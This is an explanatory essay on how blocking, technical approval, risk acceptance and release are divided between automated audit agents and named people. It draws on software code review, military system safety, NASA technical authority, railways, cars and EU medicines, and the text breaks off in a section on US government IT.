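# Human authority over automated audit: blocking, technical approval and acceptance of residual risk

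## What an automated audit decides and what it leaves to people

An audit is a check of a product, a change or a process against stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) says the check should also be systematic, independent and documented, and should rest on objective evidence such as measurements and test results. ISO still defines an auditor as a "person who conducts an audit", but in an automated audit, software does the checking. Software companies have long run simple automated audits on every change they make. AI systems now carry out more ambitious ones, in which they read a change, look for faults and report what they find. Some can also block the change or declare it fit to proceed.

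The word "approval" covers several different acts, which makes it hard to discuss how much of this a machine should decide. On GitHub, for example, a service where programmers store and review code, a programmer submits a proposed change as a pull request, which waits for review before someone merges it into the main body of software. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's AI reviewer, Copilot, now includes in every review an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. This opinion has no formal effect, but administrators can switch on a second function, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires before a merge. Copilot's assessment of the code may be the same in both cases, and in neither has anyone decided whether the risk left in the software is acceptable.

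An audit and the decisions around it comprise seven acts:

| Act | Question | What it rests on | What follows |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Setting the scope | Which version, uses, conditions and requirements does the audit cover? | The purpose of the product and the needs of the people it affects | Whatever lies outside goes unexamined |
| Finding | Does the product miss a requirement, or lack proof of meeting it? | A comparison of code, a test or a record with one requirement | A record that someone has to deal with; work may continue |
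| Evidence request | What would settle the point? | A gap in the evidence | Someone supplies the named test, analysis or record, or the audit reaches no result |
| Block | Should work stop until someone deals with the finding? | A finding, and a rule on which findings stop work | Work waits until someone closes the finding or an authorised person overrides the block |
| Technical approval | Does the evidence show that the product meets the stated requirements? | All the evidence within the scope | Others may rely on the product meeting those requirements |
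| Risk acceptance | Is the remaining risk worth taking? | Estimates of harm and benefit, and the alternatives | A named person answers for going ahead |
| Release | Should the product go into use now? | The technical approval, the risk acceptance and practical readiness | The product reaches its users |

### Findings, evidence requests and blocks

A finding is a recorded statement that a product does not meet a requirement, or that nobody has shown that it does. ISO's definition also includes favourable results. Findings of missing proof are easy to misread as reports of a fault. A finding that an alarm is late needs a different response from a finding that nobody has tested whether it is late. The second needs an evidence request, which names the test, analysis or record that would settle the question.

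An automated audit's findings stop work only if people have already written a rule for which findings should do so. *Code Review*, the manual for a pull-request reviewer from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a tool that marks some findings as bugs to fix before merging but always returns a neutral result, which never prevents a merge. A team that wants a block has to build one. The tool publishes a count of findings at each severity, and the team's own software can refuse the merge if the count of important ones is above zero.

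GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch* describes such a rule. The scanner labels each finding an error, a warning or a note. If an administrator sets the threshold at "Warning and above", errors and warnings block the merge but notes do not. A developer can unblock the merge by fixing the finding or by dismissing it with a reason, such as its being a false positive.

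A dismissal of that kind amounts to a claim that the finding is wrong or does not apply. In an override, an authorised person agrees that the finding is right and records a decision to proceed anyway. Many engineering organisations call this a waiver. ERA's *Concession*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the 2015 ISO term for something very similar: permission to use or release a product that does not conform, generally for a limited quantity or period and for a specific use. Software tools can make dismissals and overrides hard to tell apart. A developer in a hurry could use GitHub's dismiss button on a genuine fault, and only the reason typed into the box might show this.

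### Fixed checks and audit agents

A fixed check applies a rule and returns pass or fail, so the person who wrote the rule has already made the judgement. One example is a test that triggers an alarm and measures the delay. Another is the scanner that GitHub describes, which compares code with a set of rules. Its severity labels reflect the harm that breaking each rule typically does, regardless of what the scanned program is for. A fixed check can be badly wrong about a particular case, but people can read the rule and see why.

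An audit agent is an AI system that plans and runs the audit itself. Anthropic's reviewer sends out several agents at once, each looking for a different class of fault in the change and the code around it. The tool then checks the suspected faults against how the code actually behaves, to remove false positives, and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Unlike a fixed check, an audit agent decides where to look and how serious a fault is. If a team's rule blocks every change with an "important" finding, then by rating severity the agent in effect decides which changes stop, although a person wrote the rule.

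People can take back some of that discretion when they set the scope of the audit. Anthropic's customers can write an instruction file that defines which faults count as important, which folders to skip and what proof the agent must give before it posts a finding. In Anthropic's training material, the team's technical lead writes this file. By default, the tool looks for bugs that would break a working product and ignores missing tests, so a clean review is not evidence that the tests are complete. A run that crashes or times out does not block the merge either. A team that treats every unblocked change as approved could therefore merge code that no agent has examined.

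An approval's scope also limits how long it lasts. When a programmer adds new code to a pull request, GitHub cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human reviewer's, and the programmer must request a new review.

### Why technical approval and risk acceptance differ in kind

Technical approval is a statement that the evidence shows the product meets the stated requirements. Judging this can take skill. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) that makers of these pumps submit a safety case, which consists of a claim about the device, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Engineers may disagree about whether a bench test represents conditions in a hospital ward well enough, but this is a factual question that a better test could settle.

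Risk acceptance is the decision of an authorised person to proceed with a known residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. Tests cannot settle this decision, because two people can agree on every measurement and still differ on whether a hospital should accept a few late alarms a year in exchange for a better pump. The person who decides also acts on behalf of the patients who bear the risk, who have usually had no say. Organisations therefore tend to give the decision to a particular office or person, the risk acceptance authority, and often reserve greater risks for more senior people. Someone else may assess the evidence. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), a guide from the United States standards agency, lists the assessor of a computer system's controls and the official who authorises the system as separate roles.

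Managers can accept a whole class of risks in advance by writing a policy, leaving software to decide only which cases belong to that class. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that the criteria for deciding whether a risk needs reducing rest on a policy that top management establishes. If the policy declares every risk below a certain level acceptable, software can compare each estimate with that level. This seems reasonable for routine cases, though it can make risk acceptance look like one more technical approval.

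The method is also inadequate when risks add up, because a policy for single risks doesn't cover their combined effect. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* points out that several small risks, each acceptable alone, can combine into an unexpectedly large one. ISO (2019), the medical-device standard that BSI explains, has separate clauses for weighing benefit against risk and for evaluating the overall residual risk.

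### An invented example: the late pump alarm

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, and sounds an alarm if something blocks the line, such as a kink in the tube. The FDA lists alarm failure among the most frequently reported problems with these pumps, and nuisance alarms as a reason why people miss or ignore a pump's warnings. The following example, including its figures, is invented. A manufacturer's pump has too many nuisance alarms, so its engineers change the software to require that pressure in the line stay high for longer before the alarm sounds. False alarms fall by half, but some true alarms will come later.

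The company's safety director limits the audit to version 4.2 of the software, used for adult patients in hospital, on mains and battery power. The requirement is that in a test of 1,000 simulated blockages, on either power source, the alarm sounds within five minutes at least 995 times and never takes longer than eight minutes. She also instructs the audit agent to look for missing tests.

The agent reads the change and traces the other parts of the software that use the same timer. One of them slows down the pressure readings when the battery runs low, but the engineers tested the new alarm only on mains power. The agent records a finding that nobody has shown the alarm to be fast enough on a low battery. Every existing test passed, and a fixed check would have reported only that unless somebody had written a rule for this gap. The agent grades the finding as serious, and the company's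 rules block any change with a serious finding about an alarm. The agent then requests the missing evidence, a run of 1,000 simulated blockages on a low battery.

The engineers run the test. The alarm sounds within five minutes in 998 of 1,000 trials and takes just under seven minutes in the other two. That meets the requirement, so the agent closes the finding, lifts the block and gives technical approval to version 4.2 on mains and battery power. If the alarm had been on time in only 990 trials, the agent would have had to withhold technical approval, and the director could have gone ahead only by overriding the block and accepting a larger risk.

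A small known risk remains. On a low battery, about two blockages in 1,000 will set off a late alarm, and because this estimate rests on only two late alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as seven in 1,000. An extra two minutes makes no difference with most drugs, but it could harm a patient who depends on a fast-acting drug to keep up blood pressure. The agent can present the risk and its calculations to the safety director, but she decides whether patients should run that risk so that nurses hear fewer false alarms, and her name goes on the decision. She may accept the risk, refuse it and send the engineers back to the battery software, or accept it for a narrower scope, say by ruling out blood-pressure drugs on battery power until the next version. If the company classes the late alarm as an unresolved software fault, the FDA also recommends explaining why the fault could not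 cause harm, which would be hard to do for the blood-pressure patient.

Release is a separate decision from accepting the risk. ERA's *Release*, again using ISO's 2015 wording, defines it as permission to proceed to the next stage of a process. The director could accept the risk in March and still hold the update until June, while hospitals train their nurses. In the United States, the company probably could not decide on release alone, since the FDA expects most changes to infusion pumps to require a new submission.

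### Three views of the machine's authority

One view is that an automated audit should only advise. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* takes this position on the company's own reviewer, saying that it won't approve pull requests: "that's still a human call". Another view is that an automated audit may block unsafe work but not approve any work. The most permissive view is that it may also approve work, at least within limits. GitHub, for example, lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve. The choice among these views depends on whether automated auditors are accurate enough and independent enough of whoever built the product, whether a human approver catches what the machine misses, and whether a person can answer for a risk that a machine assessed.

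## Who accepts residual risk in military systems and spaceflight

In the pump example, one safety director accepted the risk for every patient. The US military and NASA spread the decision over several people. Military engineers grade each risk, and the grade determines how senior the official who accepts it must be. NASA leaves acceptance to the manager in charge, but specialists outside that manager's chain of command have to agree first. Both systems show how a machine could influence the decision to accept a risk without making that decision itself.

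### How the military grades a risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the military's method. A weapon programme's staff and its contractor write down their approach to safety, identify the hazards, assess the risk from each one, choose measures to reduce it, put them in place and verify that they work. An authorised official then accepts whatever risk remains, and the programme tracks it for the rest of the system's life.

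Risk here combines the severity of an accident with its probability. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could cause someone to miss a day of work or do $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible. Since one death is enough for the worst category, a fault that could kill one mechanic has the same severity rating as one that could crash a full transport aircraft.

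Engineers then choose a probability level. Over the life of one item, a frequent accident is likely to occur often, a probable one several times and an occasional one at some point. A remote accident is unlikely but possible. An improbable one is so unlikely that engineers can assume it will never happen to that item, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Engineers should use measured failure rates where they have representative data, and otherwise they go by these verbal descriptions. The two judgements together give the level of risk:

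| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard to this level. The department also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then alarms, and finally rely on signs, procedures and training.

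### Who may accept each level

An official must accept a known risk before a defence programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a binding department-wide instruction, assigns this decision by level of risk. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads weapons buying for a service such as the Army, or to the defence acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. The programme manager, who runs a single programme, accepts medium and low risks, which make up 11 of the 20 combinations of severity and probability in the risk matrix.

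Serious and high risks also need the formal agreement of a user representative. When the military puts a system into service, the representative is the command that officially speaks for its users. For a test or demonstration, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment in danger. The representative must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts the risk. A briefing published by NDIA (2015), the US defence industry's association, gives the example of one general dealing with another, and includes air shows among the events that need this agreement. For medium and low risks, the representative takes part in the process, but the programme manager doesn't need formal agreement.

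The department defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation", so no level of risk is acceptable or forbidden in itself. An executive might accept a high risk to get armour to soldiers already under fire, and a programme manager might refuse a medium one because the repair is cheap. An audit agent could rate every risk correctly and still be unable to determine which ones to accept. Under the medical-device policies described earlier, by contrast, managers can declare a whole class of risks acceptable in advance.

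Programme reviewers and the officials who decide whether to put a system into service must consider the status of every serious and high risk.

These levels still appear to be in force, although the related documents have changed. The 2012 standard refers to another instruction, DoDI 5000.02, for the definition of the acceptance authorities. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), which replaced that instruction, records that its engineering rules moved to the engineering instruction that now names the officials. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the standard, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amendment of September 2023 as the current version. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a change to DoDI 5000.02 in April 2026 but no revision of the engineering instruction since 2020. An NDIA presentation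 describes a working group whose options include revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting a non-government one.

One of the job titles, programme executive officer, is out of date. In November 2025 the head of the department, Pete Hegseth, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the programme executive offices (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force made the change for all its programme executive officers on 4 July 2026 (AFACPO, 2026, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*). Its process guide treats the two titles as synonymous until the policies adopt the new one, so the new executives presumably accept serious safety risks as well.

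### How the probability decides who signs

A hypothetical rocket launcher could fire while soldiers are reloading it, which would be catastrophic, but only if two safety switches both failed. If engineers judge the probability of this to be remote, the risk is serious, so a programme executive officer must decide whether to accept it and the soldiers' command must agree. If engineers can reduce the probability to improbable, the risk is medium, and the programme manager may accept it without the command's agreement.

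The engineers could achieve this by fitting a third switch and verifying that it works, or by revising their estimate. The matrix gives the same result in both cases. Suppose each switch has a 5 in 10,000 chance of failing at some point in the launcher's life. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.0005 × 0.0005, or one in four million, which counts as improbable. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both switches, such as water in a shared connector, the chance of losing both is at least 0.0005 × 0.01, or five in a million. That is twenty times higher and puts the hazard back in the remote category.

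Testing the launcher is unlikely to show that the chance of failure is below one in a million. For 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure, and each trial is the entire life of a launcher. Testing the switches individually is more practical, since about 6,000 switch lifetimes without a failure would support the figure of 5 in 10,000. But tests on single switches can't show how often one cause disables both, so the one-in-a-million figure depends on someone's argument about the design.

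Whoever argues that failures are independent also influences who accepts the risk. Under the 2020 instruction, the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager, assesses the risks and documents their acceptance. A rating of "improbable" spares the manager from having to convince both a more senior official and the soldiers' command. Even an honest engineer may find the argument for independence more persuasive than an outsider would.

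An audit agent that assigned the probability would have the same influence. Its output would look like a technical estimate, and it would not have accepted any risk, but a low estimate could mean that the executive no longer made the decision and the soldiers' agreement was no longer required. The agent could also send the decision to a higher authority, for example by finding a shared connector that the engineers had missed.

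If the agent grades a risk too high, a senior official examines it and can question the estimate, but if it grades a risk too low, nobody above the programme manager needs to see it. It would therefore be reasonable to let an agent raise a probability on its own, but to require a named engineer, and perhaps the more senior official too, to confirm any reduction that moves a hazard to a lower risk level.

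The department already has people who could provide some of this scrutiny. Its acquisition executives appoint independent review teams, whose members are free of influence from the programme's managers and report directly to the executive. But these teams review programmes only periodically and look for critical issues that could jeopardise them, so they are a poor substitute for a second opinion on each risk estimate that allows a lower-ranking person to sign.

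A programme may also use its own definitions and matrix if it gets formal approval under its service's policy. Software could apply such a matrix to thousands of hazards, but adopting one determines who answers for which risks, so the officials who would otherwise have had to accept those risks should make that decision.

### Software risks and missing evidence

Under the Department of Defense's standard, engineers assess software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware, because the probability of a software function failing is difficult to determine and cannot be drawn from historical data. The most demanding category is for software that acts autonomously when nobody and nothing can safely intervene in time to prevent an accident. The lower categories cover software that leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, software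 whose commands need something else to complete them, software that only informs an operator, and software with no effect on safety.

The combination determines how thoroughly the programme must examine the software. If the launcher's software can fire a rocket with no chance of intervention, the programme must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If a separate control must complete the command to fire, and independent safeguards cover each hazard, the programme can omit the code analysis.

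When a programme leaves out some of the required work, the omission itself receives a risk level, which would be high for the launcher's autonomous software. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk. Only an acquisition executive can accept it, and the users must agree. The manager cannot treat the lack of evidence as a reason to proceed, even though the software may be sound.

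This is a stronger form of the evidence request described earlier. An automated audit could check which analyses exist and set the risk level by rule, without judging whether the software is dangerous. It would have more difficulty judging the quality of an analysis. A programme could use an AI system to produce all the required documents quickly, and an audit that only checked that they existed would then remove a useful obstacle.

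### When an acceptance runs out

Military officials accept a risk for a particular version of a system. The department defines the risk of a test, a demonstration or a system's introduction into service in terms of a specified configuration of hardware and software during that event. The programme must hand over a record of the configuration behind each acceptance, and the government keeps it for the life of the system. One system may need several acceptances. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the rules, treats tests, entry into service and the period afterwards as separate scenarios.

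If an official accepts the launcher's risk for a test in March and the programme installs new software in April, the March acceptance does not cover a test of the new version. After a system enters service, the programme office must watch for changes in its users, missions, interfaces, hardware and software, and for new accident data. Staff must reassess the risk after a change, but someone must accept it again only if they find a new hazard or a higher level of risk. For example, a move from a desert to ships could let salt water into the launcher's connector. The probability might then rise from improbable to remote, and the decision would pass from the programme manager to a more senior official.

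GitHub's practice of cancelling an approval when a programmer adds new code is stricter about changes but covers much less. Software can easily compare the version in use with the version that an official accepted, and block the work if they differ. Changes in the operating environment are harder to detect, because a unit that starts carrying its launchers by sea may not think to tell the programme office. The department therefore expects programmes to have procedures for keeping their risk staff informed, such as including them in the process that controls system changes.

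### NASA's separate technical authorities

NASA's present arrangement grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and damaged its heat shielding. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

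The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements and the waivers from them. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would be responsible for those requirements and have sole power to grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

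NASA adopted the principle in a modified form. Its management rules for spaceflight, NPR 7120.5, separate programmatic authority from technical authority. Programme and project managers hold programmatic authority and answer for cost, schedule and results. Technical authority has three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Each runs from the head of the agency, through a chief officer at headquarters, to people who work alongside the projects but are not funded by them.

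A technical authority can refuse to let a project depart from a requirement in its field, and can demand evidence before deciding. At NASA's Ames Research Center, for example, a manager who wants to tailor a requirement must coordinate the change with all the relevant authorities and give them engineering analysis, alternatives, the effects on schedule, cost and performance, and an assessment of the residual risk.

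The responsible manager formally accepts a residual risk to safety or mission success and remains answerable for the mission, but others must agree first. The responsible technical authorities must concur on the technical merits and agree that the risk is acceptable. If human safety is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their official representatives and the managers above them, must formally consent. On a crewed flight, the astronauts or their representatives therefore have a say, which patients in the pump example did not.

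A technical authority's concurrence therefore goes further than technical approval. An audit agent could help with the technical judgement by checking calculations or looking for missing tests. But if NASA let the agent concur in the authority's place, a machine would make half of the decision that the Columbia board wanted to protect from managers.

NASA's technical authorities are less separate from projects than the board proposed. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, which describes the system in its early years, allows an engineer with delegated technical authority to serve as the same project's systems engineering manager, subject to conditions. In some cases the project manager must also agree to the engineer's appointment. NASA considered this compatible with the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". An engineer in this position knows the project well but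 is less independent than someone with no duties in it.

### How formal dissent moves up the hierarchy

When a manager and a technical authority disagree, they first try to resolve the issue together. If they fail, it moves to successively higher levels of both chains of command, up to the head of NASA if necessary. The rules call for a resolution before the manager acts, whenever possible. But the manager may go ahead during the dispute if this seems to be in the project's best interest and the next level up in both chains knows, so a technical authority's refusal is weaker than a block in software.

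Other staff can use the process too. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway, or can register a formal dissent if the matter seems important enough for senior managers to review. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The case goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told about it. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal further. NASA changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent" in August 2020 and updated the process, according to its governance policy (NASA, 2023).

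The joint document matters because senior managers often know a technical problem only from a summary, and the people who write the summary may want to proceed. With formal dissent, the engineer who objects helps write what the decision-maker reads. An audit agent could supply findings for this document. Requiring a named engineer to adopt the agent's objection would be simpler, since somebody has to defend it to senior managers and decide whether to appeal.

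### Whether rank survives schedule pressure

A required senior signature can become a formality when a programme is late. A senior official has many decisions to make, knows less about each system than its engineers do, and is often responsible for delivering it on time. The American military's recent reforms may add to this pressure. Lopez quotes Hegseth describing each portfolio acquisition executive as the "single accountable official", and the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives the power to adjust a system's features quickly to deliver "on time and under budget". The same executives may have to delay a weapon over a serious safety risk while under orders to deliver it faster.

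Columbia is good evidence for this criticism. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the fuel tank and hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Managers did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly. They asked for a study, cleared the next flight to launch and let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia had taken off. The investigation board found that pressure to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004 had influenced the shuttle's managers. These managers had followed a review process with many senior signatures, much as their predecessors had when they repeatedly waived a launch constraint before the Challenger disaster of 1986.

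Defenders of assigning risk acceptance by rank can reply that only senior officials have the means to choose a safer alternative. A programme manager usually can't extend a deadline or find the money for a redesign, but an acquisition executive often can. Investigators can also use a written acceptance to establish who knew about the risk. Neither the military nor NASA relies on rank alone, since soldiers' commands and technical authorities also have to agree. These have less to gain from an early delivery.

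The last of these points seems the strongest. Columbia's managers were already senior, and the board wanted people with no responsibility for the schedule to control the requirements, rather than sending the same decisions to even more senior managers. That independence needs continual protection. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that a safety panel has again urged NASA to keep its technical authority strong and independent as commercial spaceflight expands.

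But neither rank nor independence helps if nobody asks the right people to accept the risk. Shuttle managers regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so the danger to the crew was not presented to them as a risk to accept or refuse. The board wanted to address this earlier step, when hazards are classified, by having an independent authority decide what counts as an anomaly. Today, an engineer or an audit agent might record a hazard as improbable at the same step.

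## Independent assessment and release in railways, cars, medicines and government IT

The Columbia investigators wanted the people who judged the evidence to be independent of the people who wanted to fly. European railways, carmakers and US government agencies use an independent assessor for the same purpose. The assessor is a person or body that judges the evidence and does not answer to those who built the system or want it released. Medicines manufacturers in the European Union instead have a specially qualified person decide whether each batch may leave the factory. Only some of these regimes let the owner overrule an unfavourable assessment.

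### Railways

A company that changes part of the European railway system must first decide whether the change is significant for safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which the EU amended in 2015, calls this company the proposer. It may be a train operator, a track manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. The proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether staff could monitor and reverse it, and what it adds to other recent changes. If the proposer judges the change not to be significant, it only has to keep documents justifying this decision, and no independent assessor needs to see them. The project's own staff therefore make the first decision, much as a military programme's engineers do when they estimate a probability.

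For a significant change, the proposer identifies the hazards, sets safety requirements and shows that the system meets them. An assessment body then checks both the process and the results. The assessment body can be a person or an organisation, inside or outside the company, but it must be competent and independent, and must exercise professional judgement. A national body usually accredits or recognises it. The proposer appoints the assessor unless the law has already designated one.

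Suppose a train operator installs new software to control its doors. The assessor finds that the operator tested the doors only at straight platforms, although some trains stop at curved ones, where the driver can't see every door. The assessor must report the scope and limits of the assessment, any failures to comply, recommendations and conclusions. The regulation has no fixed list of verdicts, such as pass and fail. The operator decides whether and how to act on the conclusions, but must justify any disagreement in writing. It then signs its own declaration that all identified hazards and their risks "are controlled to an acceptable level".

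The assessor's report is thus a technical opinion, and the proposer's declaration is the nearest thing to risk acceptance. The regulation does not require the declaration to be signed by someone of a particular office or rank, so the operator can presumably choose who signs. The operator cannot transfer its responsibility for the risk assessment to the assessor or to the company that wrote the door software.

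The declaration does not cover hazards that nobody has identified. An audit agent that noticed the curved platforms could therefore make the declaration more reliable without having authority over it. If anyone finds a new hazard while the operator is demonstrating that the doors are safe, the operator must record it and reassess the risk.

The proposer has less freedom than an American acquisition executive to decide which risks are acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The assessor may not dictate the method. If a suitable code covers a hazard and the proposer applies it properly, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.

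The regulation also sets numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure will occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million operating hours.

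Software can easily compare an estimate with these limits, but the comparison does not settle whether the risk across a whole railway is acceptable. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running for 5,000 hours a year over 30 years, operates for 150 million hours. A function that fails on average once in a billion hours would be expected to fail 0.15 times over the life of the fleet, which means about a 14% chance of at least one failure. Ten such functions would be expected to fail 1.5 times in total. The regulation therefore warns against using the limits as targets for a whole railway.

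The proposer must also show that sound development processes control systematic faults, which are mistakes built into a system and do not occur at random. If the door software mishandles one combination of signals, it will do so on every train that receives that combination, and a low average failure rate is little help in predicting when that will happen.

When the change involves a vehicle that needs official authorisation, the national safety authority must accept the proposer's declaration. It can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. A written disagreement between the operator and its assessor might help the authority demonstrate that risk.

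Another assessor is not allowed to reopen the report for a new user of the same system, but only if the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and the criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. A favourable report on doors at straight platforms would not carry over to a line with curved platforms.

### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for preventing dangerous faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The part on early design, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazard and risk analysis. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Unintended steering at high speed would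 typically receive a D.

The ASIL determines how independent the assessor must be. At level D, the assessor's management, resources and release authority must be independent of the department that did the work. At level C, the assessor only has to be outside the team and report to a different manager. At level B, the standard recommends, but does not require, an assessment by someone other than the author of the work. At level A, it neither requires nor recommends one. A carmaker can use its own employees at every level if they meet these conditions.

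The assessor examines the case for the system's safety and the evidence behind it. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains that spoken assurances are not enough and that the assessment should include audits and reviews of important documents. The assessor then recommends accepting the system's functional safety, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it. A conditional acceptance might require the steering supplier to finish a test at low temperature before production starts. After a rejection, the company must correct the problems and repeat the assessment.

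A person at the company then approves the release for production. The record must include this person's name and signature and the system's version and configuration. The company chooses who approves the release, and the standard does not limit the role to a particular profession. The standard also has no separate signature for residual risk, so whoever approves the release accepts the remaining risk.

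A favourable ISO 26262 assessment covers malfunctions but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. A camera that works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian in fog may be dangerous without having a fault that the standard covers. ZVEI regards compliance as the minimum for functional safety but not as generally sufficient for a safe product. The person who releases the car therefore has to consider risks that the assessor did not examine.

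ISO 26262 is a standard, not a law, so much of a rejection's practical force comes from contracts. According to ZVEI, most carmakers' contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, so non-compliance is a breach. An audit agent could search the safety case for missing tests, but the standard's levels of independence would be awkward to apply to it because an agent has no manager or department. A carmaker would have to assess the independence of the people who choose the agent, write its instructions and can rerun it when they dislike the result.

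### Medicines

In the EU, a medicine needs two kinds of approval before it reaches patients. A regulator first authorises the medicine after weighing its benefits against its risks, and a Qualified Person then certifies each batch. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on human medicines, requires manufacturers to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. Qualified Persons normally need a degree-level education in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and practical experience in medicines manufacturing.

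The manufacturer's laboratory tests samples, production staff record how they made the batch, and quality staff investigate anything that went wrong. The Qualified Person uses this evidence to decide whether the batch complies with the law, good manufacturing practice and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. The company may not sell the batch unless she certifies it.

The Qualified Person's certification of a batch is closer to technical approval than to risk acceptance. The regulator has already accepted the risk of the medicine's known side effects, and the Qualified Person cannot accept a larger risk on patients' behalf. If a batch of antibiotics fails its registered specification for purity, she may not certify it, even if hospitals are running short. She has some discretion after an unexpected event in production, such as a mixer stopping for ten minutes. If the batch still meets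 every registered specification, she may certify it once an investigation has shown that the event did not compromise quality, safety or effectiveness.

The Qualified Person can delegate many checks to trained staff and rely on another Qualified Person's confirmation of an earlier stage of manufacture, but only a Qualified Person can certify the finished batch. The duty is personal, and national authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for neglecting it.

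The 2011 version of Annex 11 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice requires any computer system that records certification and batch release to let only Qualified Persons certify batches, to identify the person certifying and to use an electronic signature. A computer can collect the test results, compare them with their limits and hold a batch whose records are incomplete. Some manufacturers can use measurements made during production instead of testing the finished product, but a Qualified Person still has to certify the batch.

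RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on a revised Annex 11, which covers computers, and a new Annex 22 on AI. The draft of Annex 22 advised that critical manufacturing applications not use generative AI, large language models, or other models that keep learning in use or whose outputs are probabilistic. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* adds that the draft provides for continuous monitoring of AI systems and for human review where necessary.

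Many manufacturers and other respondents objected to banning a whole technology. They wanted rules based on the intended use and its risk, according to GMP Publishing, an industry guidance publisher. The European Medicines Agency was reassessing the restriction and arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft was still not final by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). The agency planned to finish revising Annex 11 in the last quarter of 2026, according to its work plan, which GMP Publishing reproduces.

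Even if the final Annex 22 allowed language models in critical work, that alone would not let a model certify a batch. A model might compare a thousand pages of production records and flag a missing temperature reading, but Annex 11 and the directive would still reserve certification for a Qualified Person. New pharmaceutical legislation is due to replace the directive, as *EU Pharma Package* explains, so the legal basis for the Qualified Person's role will move to a new text.

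### Government computer systems

US federal agencies use the Risk Management Framework to decide whether a computer system is secure enough to operate. An assessor examines whether the system's security measures are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect. The assessor also judges how severe any weaknesses are and can recommend repairs. If the agency repairs a weakness, the assessor tests again and updates the report but keeps the original result, so that later readers can see what was wrong.

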